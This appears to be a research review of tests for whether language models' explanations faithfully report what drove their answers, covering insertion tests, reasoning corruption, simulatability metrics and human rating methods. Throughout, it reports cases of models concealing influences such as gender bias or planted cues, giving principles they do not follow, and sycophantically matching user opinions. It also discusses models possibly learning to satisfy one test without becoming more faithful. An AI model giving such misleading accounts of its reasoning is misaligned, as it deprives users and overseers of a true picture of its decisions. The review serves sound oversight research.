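A hint test needs a cue that suggests an answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for ordinary words that change the answer when inserted. In one example, a model is told about a man in a black suit and must decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes its answer to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

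They tested small models that they had trained to answer and explain. On a sentence-comparison dataset, the explanation omitted the inserted text in 49% to 58% of the examples whose answer changed. On two commonsense datasets, it did so in 74% to 88% of such examples. These figures combine random and learned insertions. Failures as a share of all examples reached 59%, but that share is harder to interpret because trying more insertions would probably find more failures in the same model.

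A model can pass this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. It then mentions every word that changed its answer, along with every word that didn't. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, address this by correlating the effect of each insertion with whether the explanation mentions it:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)(M_i - \bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}}$$

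Here $M_i$ is 1 if the explanation mentions insertion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar I$ and $\bar M$ are averages. The effect $I_i$ is the total shift in the model's probabilities, where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are its probabilities for each answer $y$ before and after the insertion:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_i(y) - Q_i(y)|$$

If an insertion lowers the probability of "scam" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "genuine" from 0.1 to 0.8, the effect is 0.7. By this measure, an insertion that moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.49 has a larger effect than one that moves it from 0.49 to 0.51, although only the second changes the top answer.

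The correction can change which explanations score better. Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted 24% of the answer-changing words on one commonsense dataset and 29% on the sentence comparisons, so the commonsense explanations score better on the mention-only test. But those explanations tended to repeat the question, and their correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence comparisons.

When probabilities are unavailable, $I_i$ can simply be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found that this version accounts for 92% of the variance in the original score. Suppose model X also mentions the security team's note in 4 of the 80 cases where its answer stayed the same. Its score is

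$$\frac{8 \times 76 - 12 \times 4}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 12 \times 88}} \approx 0.43$$

Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. A model that mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 10% of those that don't would score 0.70 if half the insertions changed the answer. The same model would score 0.26 if only 1.4% did, which was the rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on one dataset. At that rate, most of the inserted words it mentions had no effect on the answer, so short explanations tend to score higher.

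To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths. For each length, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the explanations mention influential words no more reliably than uninfluential ones, and 1 is perfect. Larger models scored higher across model families. However, these were everyday commonsense tasks, which give a capable model little incentive to hide how it decided.

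### Changing whole concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as age or urgency rather than single words, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change one concept at a time in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and after they swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

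Their method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing.
2. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the average change in the distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
3. The second model checks how often the explanations present each concept as a reason.
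4. The score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

One question may have only a few concepts, so they use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
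| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each column is based on only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The patterns behind the scores are more useful. One question asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o usually declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it often chose one of the men, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of income had apparently led it to decline, but its explanations didn't include this reason.

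In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers the most. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

When concepts carry the same information, such as "within 24 hours" and "immediately" in a bank message, an evaluator should remove them together, as with redundant passages. The evaluator should also check the second model's edits, since Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in them.

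### Corrupting the reasoning or the model

If a model writes its reasoning before it answers, an evaluator can keep the question the same and change the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler, then asked the model for its answer. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the model probably hadn't needed the reasoning, so they had no strong reason to trust that reasoning as an account of the decision.

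By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions the trend because it came from a single family of models. The measure could also understate the faithfulness of capable models. Such a model may be able to answer an easy question without written reasoning, so its answer survives any damage to the text, but the text may still describe the considerations the model used internally.

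A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose a model is given the security team's note, writes an argument that the message is genuine, and bases its answer on that argument. Deleting the argument changes the answer, although the argument never mentions the note. Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish whether the answer depends on the written reasoning from whether the reasoning names what drove the answer. This report uses "faithfulness" only for the second.

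*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related procedure. A model answers the question from the explanation alone. A prompt then asks for the fewest edits that would make the explanation support another answer, and the model answers again from the edited explanation. If the answer switches, this shows that the text can determine an answer, but not that it determined the original one.

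Tutek and colleagues (2025) test a reasoning step by retraining the model to make that step less likely, while limiting changes to the rest of its behaviour. The model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If its answer changes, the knowledge in that step probably mattered. The test requires access to the model's parameters, and it works only when the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning before retraining.

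Under the scoring rule described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a whole explanation counts as faithful if unlearning even one of its steps changes the answer. This rule favors long explanations. If unlearning a step had a 10% chance of changing the answer through side effects alone, an explanation with eight independent steps would pass 57% of the time. It would be more informative to report the share of steps that pass and compare it with the effect of unlearning unrelated sentences.

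### Objections and replies

*The edited inputs are unnatural.* Inserting random adjectives often produces odd sentences, and a model's reaction to nonsense may reveal little about its normal behaviour. In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues used a language model to select the most natural 20% of insertions. They later found that many of these were still very unnatural and kept only the top 5%. Even a natural edit can have a strange effect. When they inserted "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground, Qwen's answer on whether the man was outdoors changed from "neutral" (99.8% confidence) to "entailment" (93.8%).

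Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word might work indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. They think this is rare and that the explanation should mention the word anyway. That seems demanding in the "greyish" case, since the model was given only the edited sentence, without the original to compare it with. Still, an explanation that omits the word doesn't help anyone understand the answer. Concept edits are a better guide to ordinary use because they change things a reader would recognise as reasons.

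An explanation can mention a cue without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. For example, "The professor suggests C, but I will work it out myself" denies the cue's influence, but a word search would count it as an acknowledgement. Young's main judge instead checks whether the reasoning depends on the cue to reach its answer. Word searches also ignore whether the reasoning is valid. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B argued that some horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, and this scored as a correct mention. That is fair if the aim is to find out what influenced the model, since its real reasons can be bad ones.

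Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text can't list every influence, so an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would acknowledge the cue. With the professor cue, the estimate reached about 0.9 for one small model at $k = 16$, while two others stayed below 0.5. When the cue was hidden data or a visual mark, the estimate for the small models barely rose as $k$ increased.

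They treat the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, but the chance that at least one of $k$ responses acknowledges the cue can't fall as $k$ grows. A model that acknowledged the cue in a random 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9 at $k = 16$. A user also normally reads one explanation rather than 16.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They gave models the original question $x$, without the cue, along with reasoning $c_h$ that the model had written when the cue was present. They then compared the probability $p$ of the suggested answer with its probability given the ordinary reasoning $c$:

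$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{average of } \left[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,\right]$$

With the professor cue, the effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't acknowledge the cue. The reasoning therefore had some influence on the answer. But the effect would be the same if the cue had led the model to write a persuasive argument it wouldn't otherwise have written, and a reader of that argument still wouldn't know about the cue. The objection is a good reason to call the score an acknowledgement rate instead of a faithfulness rate, but the omission still matters when the user needs to know about the cue.

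These tests compare a model's outputs with its other outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the model's actual reasoning process is usually unknown. On this view, many of the tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. This seriously limits what a high score can show, because a model may be consistent on the tested edits and misreport everything else. A failure is more informative. If swapping the candidates' genders barely changes which gender GPT-3.5 prefers, its explanations leave something out, regardless of how the model reasons internally.

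*Capable models may stop following planted cues.* The test can only score cases in which a cue changes the answer. At Qwen's rate of 1.4%, an evaluator would need to insert cues about 7,000 times to get 100 such cases. Those cases would also be unusual, probably ones in which the model was already unsure.

In Young's results, susceptibility to cues doesn't simply decline with ability. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 both answered about 87% of questions correctly without cues, but the cues changed 41% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 20% of MiniMax-M2.5's. Newer models may well be more resistant. When cues no longer change a model's answers, the evaluator can test concepts that the model has to use, such as the sender or the request in the bank message. A low influence rate suggests that the model is robust, but it should not count as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

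### Training models to report their reasons

Researchers can also use these tests to train models. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, published late in 2025, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka blanked out each word of an input to find the one that most influenced the model's answer, then trained the model to name it. To check the result, they blanked out whichever word the trained model named. On one sentiment dataset, the share of answers that changed rose from 12% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model, so most answers still stayed the same. Training on correct answers alone had almost no effect on that share.

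Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers more faithfully in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word or opinion that had changed the answer, or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions in the training data were influential, so always or never mentioning them would earn only half the possible reward. For random words, the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The best score on an unfamiliar dataset was 0.69.

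They also checked whether the trained models had learned shortcuts. The models didn't copy more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an insertion, but their explanations became shorter, which reduces the risk of an unnecessary mention. Training on random words transferred only weakly to user opinions (0.18 for Llama), and training on user opinions didn't transfer to random words.

A more basic problem is that Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which insertions were influential. If training changed the model's decisions, the model was rewarded for explaining the decisions it would have made before training. They acknowledge this but didn't measure how much the decisions changed.

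In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets another model predict what the answer would have been without the cue. When the reasoning doesn't make this possible, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and training favours the new version. On a dataset of sentence comparisons, the other model's detection rate for answers influenced by the cue rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

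The most useful check used a second predictor that was given the answer but not the reasoning. Its accuracy on the cue tests stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the reasoning rather than from more predictable answers. On more varied changes to the questions, the gains were only about two percentage points, and on two of four datasets they came from more predictable answers.

The training also worked on cues that it had not included, but much less well on cues *against* an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect. A score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The training does not make models ignore cues. After training, one model judged that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and answered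 that eating it was fine. The answer was as sycophantic as before, but the explanation now showed the reason for it.

A model may learn to satisfy one test without becoming more faithful in general, so the best check is a different kind of test. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to score well on tests that edit the reasoning, then applied the unlearning test. Scores improved in 40 of 48 comparisons, though the size of the gains varied widely. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the reasoning edits in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on another. Both kinds of test mainly measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. A model could improve on both and still not mention the security team's note, so a hint test with unfamiliar cues would be a valuable addition.

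## Measuring how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

Hint and edit tests check for influences that an explanation leaves out. Researchers can also test whether someone who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do next, which they call simulatability. In the self-classifying variant of the bank example, an observer sees the message, the model's answer "scam" and a second message that lacks the demand for instant action. The observer guesses how the model will classify the second message, first without explanation A and then with it. If the explanation is informative, guesses made with it should be right more often.

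An explanation can predict a model's behaviour even if the reasons it gives are bad ones. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability as a training objective, gives the example of a model that claims to refuse requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the claim is accurate, a user can predict from it when the model will refuse too much or too little.

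### Explanations that give away the answer

In some early tests, the observer had to predict the model's answer to the same input that the explanation was about. This is too easy if the explanation ends with "so the message is a scam", because the observer can just copy the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for this. They trained a small language model as the observer and had it predict each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking the answer. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

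$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with input and explanation} - \text{accuracy with input alone}$$

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Showing the explanations raises the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80 for the leaking ones and lowers it from 12 to 10 for the other 20. The gains are 0.25 and −0.10, and the LAS is their mean, 0.075. The uncorrected gain over all 100 is 0.18, which obscures the drop in correct predictions for the non-leaking explanations.

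The correction can change which explanations score best. On a set of commonsense questions, the observer predicted 92.3% of answers from one model's explanations and 90.1% from human-written ones, but the LAS was −1.3 points for the model and 14.7 for the humans. However, because LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, a small group can have a large effect on the score. On a second dataset, about 97% of human-written explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half of the score.

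Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings barely correlated with the LAS of individual examples. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is less of a problem if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is factually sound, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

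For each explanation, a language model writes several related questions, known as counterfactual inputs. People then infer the tested model's answer to each one, or mark the question as impossible to infer. Two scores follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inferred answers that match the model's actual answers}}{\text{questions for which people could infer an answer}}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between those questions}$$

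"All messages that ask for account details are scams" is more general than "messages from this bank that ask for account details are scams", because it applies to a wider variety of messages. It may also be less precise. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision scores, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

Human annotators need a rule for what counts as an inference from an explanation. If a model compares lifespans to explain why a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, some people will think this predicts its answer about turtles and sharks, while others will object that the explanation mentions neither animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether the original question, answer and explanation together *entail* an answer to the new question. Annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, even if they disagreed with it, and use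 their own common sense for anything missing. Three people judged each question, all of whom had passed a test by answering at least 9 of 11 questions correctly. Even so, agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.50 for factual questions and 0.27 for a task in which the model chose the better of two replies.

Precision on the factual questions was 77% to 84%, depending on the model and on whether it gave its explanation before or after answering. Guessing would give about 50%, since the answers were yes or no. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure precision without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. The measure can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced models to argue for the answer the models had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

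Their best-known finding is that precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement between the human raters can't fully explain this, because their plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Each precision score was based on only about six questions, which would weaken any correlation, so a weak link is harder to rule out than a strong one. The result is still a good reason to test explanations rather than rely on people's approval of them.

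### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing comparison. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The tested model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator selects a counterfactual input that differs slightly from the original.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the tested model's answer and the counterfactual input. It predicts the tested model's next answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
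4. The tested model answers the counterfactual input, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The predictor knows the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation gains nothing by repeating it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

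If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 and the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 0 means the explanation did not change accuracy, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

Normalizing makes it possible to compare cases with different baselines, but the score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. Suppose an evaluator uses 200 altered bank messages:

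| | Baseline of 0.70 | Baseline of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the explanation | 140 | 190 |
| Correct with the explanation | 158 | 193 |
| Gain | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Normalized gain | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Normalized gain with four fewer correct | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Normalized gain with four more correct | 0.37 | 0.70 |

In the right-hand column, four fewer correct predictions would make the explanation look misleading, and four more would make it look excellent. Evaluators should always report the two accuracies and a confidence interval with the normalized score.

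### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models in January 2026 on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables, which the researchers turned into short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and other people. The tested models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five predictor models predicted the tested models' answers, and the researchers averaged their results.

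| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Every predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

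All 18 models had a positive normalized gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models scored worst, but above a modest size, scores showed no clear trend with size, and Gemma 3 4B scored highest. Making models reason for longer before answering helped little or not at all. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the raw reasoning did, although the reasoning was more than five times as long.

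Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated that even a predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores are far lower, so most of the remaining error has another cause.

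The last column of the table shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations, roughly 5% to 15% of the total, "highly misleading". That label seems too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases were probably just hard to predict. A stricter count would include only cases where the explanation turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

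Some cases clearly deserve the label. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, who are two doctors, an executive and one other man. Or it can swerve and kill their female counterparts, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and wrote that a car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve. They spared the women in both versions, so the principle they had stated didn't determine their choices.

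The average also hides large differences between subjects. The normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. A high average gain on medical tables is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations of moral choices will predict its behaviour.

### Explanations by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it has nothing to do with how the tested model decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer.

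The models' own explanations worked better than the substitutes in all five families, with average normalized gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, compared with 28.0% to 33.2%. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the employee was changed to have been there longer and have a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when given the model's own explanation and both wrong when given the other model's.

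The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitute explanations delivered around 90% of the benefit, so most of the normalized gain doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. The rest doesn't have to come from introspection either. If a model treats short tenure as a reason employees leave, it will probably do so both when it writes an explanation and when it judges the next employee. Its explanation would then help a predictor even if the model had no access to how it reached its first answer.

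### Choosing the counterfactual inputs

The score depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator chooses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* identifies three ways to choose badly.

If each test input differs from the original in only one way, it is too close to show whether the explanation captures how several factors combine. For example, a model might treat a link as suspicious only when the message also sets a deadline.

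Automatic edits can produce impossible cases. When researchers applied the concept-editing method of Matton and colleagues to tabular data, it created a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Some predictions depend on information that the explanation doesn't include. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. So a wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was bad.

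The researchers avoided most of these problems by using real rows from the tables that differed from the original in at most two features. The normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ, so scores from tests with different limits aren't comparable.

For the bank message, an evaluator could collect real messages and label each by its supposed sender, its request, and whether it contains a link or a deadline. Messages that differ in one or two labels would make good pairs. The evaluator should include many pairs where the model's answer changes and many where it stays the same, and report results separately for each group. Otherwise a predictor could do well by always repeating the original answer.

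### Predictors that ignore or misread the explanation

An informative explanation can still get a low score if the predictor doesn't use it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied predictors that guessed the outputs of small text classifiers. They made sure that the classifiers were wrong on half of the examples, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task and the class names, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

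Hiding the names of the classes forces predictors to learn from the explanations, but it brings back leakage. Poché and colleagues included a dummy explanation that simply named the predicted class, and it beat every real method. They recommend always including such a control. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger predictors may behave differently.

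Predictors also have biases that an explanation can correct by accident. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, predictors expected the tested model to change its answer too often. When the model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. A text that merely argued confidently for the original answer might have a similar effect, which could be one reason why other models' explanations worked nearly as well.

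Stronger predictors benefited less. The normalized gain was about 23% to 24% for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the other three, although the samples for the two strongest were smaller. All five predictors ranked the tested models in a similar order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain.

People may benefit even less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is around 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. In the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger automatic judge and 30 for a weaker one.

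The participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. When explanations are meant for people, a gain measured with automatic predictors does not guarantee that they will help, and evaluators should record confidence as well as accuracy.

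### Predicting an answer without naming its cause

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still name the wrong cause, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* goes too far in treating a normalized gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness. Suppose a model calls messages scams whenever they name a bank, but its explanation gives urgent demands as the reason. The explanation will fail only on messages that have one feature without the other. A sample of real messages may contain few of those, in which case the explanation will predict the model's answers very well.

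An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human observer. An explanation that lists the right factors but leaves out how the model weighs them can have the same problem.

The score is also an average over ordinary questions, so it can miss failures in special circumstances. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. For Gemma 4 12B it was −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.06), so the explanations made predictions worse. For Qwen 3.5 9B it was −0.08, which is compatible with zero. These figures don't contradict the positive averages, because the questions were chosen for the hint's effect.

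Luo and colleagues then removed from each question everything the explanation hadn't credited and asked the model again. The scores rose to 0.13 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen, though both intervals reached down to zero. This may be a sensible way to keep a hint from influencing a decision, but it changes what the model answers instead of making it report its original reasons. The higher scores therefore apply to the new answers and their explanations, and the original explanations are as unfaithful as before.

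## Collecting human ratings of plausibility and appropriateness

To find out whether an explanation is convincing or suits its reader, evaluators have to ask people. They can't check the answers the way they can check people's predictions of a model's behaviour, by looking at what the model does next. How they ask can change the result, so they should publish the exact wording of their questions, which many don't. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that one survey of text generation research found that only 35% of papers shared the questions from their human evaluations, and another survey put the figure at 16%.

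### Asking about one property at a time

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked people how far they agreed with statements about an explanation, such as "The information is accurate and grounded in the given context and data." A rater who finds the explanation accurate but too general can't clearly agree or disagree. Evaluators should ask about one property per question and tell raters what to ignore.

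The questions below use a scale from 1 to 5. The questions on clarity and perceived grounding are adapted from An and colleagues. The question on appropriateness, unlike theirs, names a reader and a purpose. The ratings for explanations A and B of the bank message are invented.

| Property | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How easy is it to understand what the explanation says? Ignore whether you agree with it. | 5 | 5 |
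| Perceived grounding | How far does the explanation refer to specific parts of the message? Ignore what it concludes from them. | 5 | 5 |
| Plausibility | How convincing do you find the explanation? Ignore how well it is written. | 5 | 3 |
| Appropriateness | A customer has just received this message and reads the explanation to decide what to do. How well does it serve that purpose? | 3 | 1 |

A loses marks for appropriateness because it warns the customer but doesn't suggest a next step. Raters will probably disagree about B's plausibility. Someone who knows that banks do suspend accounts may find it convincing, while someone else may notice that it doesn't fit the scam warning.

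When a rater sees both an answer and an explanation, "How plausible is this?" could refer to either. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an *answer* was, on a scale from "impossible" to "very likely". Reading a language model's argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by about 0.46 points. Arguments for right answers lowered their ratings by 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because arguing for something obvious made it seem doubtful. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so different raters may account for part of these shifts. Even so, an explanation can change what people think of the answer, so an evaluator who wants ratings of both should ask for them separately.

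General opinions about explanations are a poor substitute for ratings of actual explanations. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI experts how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its decisions about abusive posts. The experts then spent up to an hour judging such explanations and answered the same questions again. Their average rating fell by 48% for usefulness and by 64% for trustworthiness, a problem that a survey of expectations alone would have missed. The size of the fall is weak evidence about current systems, because there was no control group and the explanations came from small models that are now old.

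### Ratings or pairwise comparisons

Raters can also see two explanations and choose the more convincing one, instead of rating each separately. This is useful for comparing two systems because raters don't have to agree on what each score means. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* relays several complaints about rating scales, including that they are unintuitive, produce low agreement and don't suit most standard statistics.

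A comparison doesn't show whether either explanation is good, though. It also makes faults easier to see than they would be in practice. A reader who sees A beside B will notice that they interpret the same words differently, but a customer would see only one of them. Ratings are therefore better for finding out how B would seem to a customer.

Comparisons also need a specific question. Feustel and colleagues asked which of two explanations people preferred overall, and lay raters tended to choose the language model's explanation even when it contained factual errors. Answers to "Which is more convincing?" or "Which would help the customer more?" are easier to interpret than answers to "Which is better?" Raters should be allowed to rate explanations as tied. In a small preliminary study by Palta and colleagues, annotators had to pick the best of four arguments and found it hard because the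 arguments were so similar.

### Choosing the raters

An explanation is plausible to a particular audience, so the raters should belong to that audience. For the bank message, they should be customers. Rating appropriateness may require both customers, to judge whether the explanation makes the next step clear, and fraud advisers, to judge whether that step is safe.

Feustel and colleagues compared nine AI experts with eleven lay people. They rated explanations of loan and diabetes-risk predictions in 20 dialogues, each with one explanation from a fixed template and one by a language model. Both groups found the model's explanations more coherent, plausible and useful. Their ratings of factual correctness differed:

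| Raters | Template | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 | Not significant (p = 0.42) |

Feustel and colleagues report that lay people found the model's explanations more accurate than the templates, but the difference is so small that it could easily be due to chance. Lay people and experts gave the model's explanations nearly the same average score. They disagreed mainly about the templates, some of which were quite technical, so the lay raters may have marked down accurate text because it was hard to follow. The experts do seem to have caught more errors in explanations based on SHAP values, where they gave the model 2.35 and lay people gave it 3.29.

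All these averages are unreliable, because raters within each group hardly agreed on factual correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay people, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. Checking facts against the evidence, as in a test of support, is safer than asking raters for their impression of accuracy.

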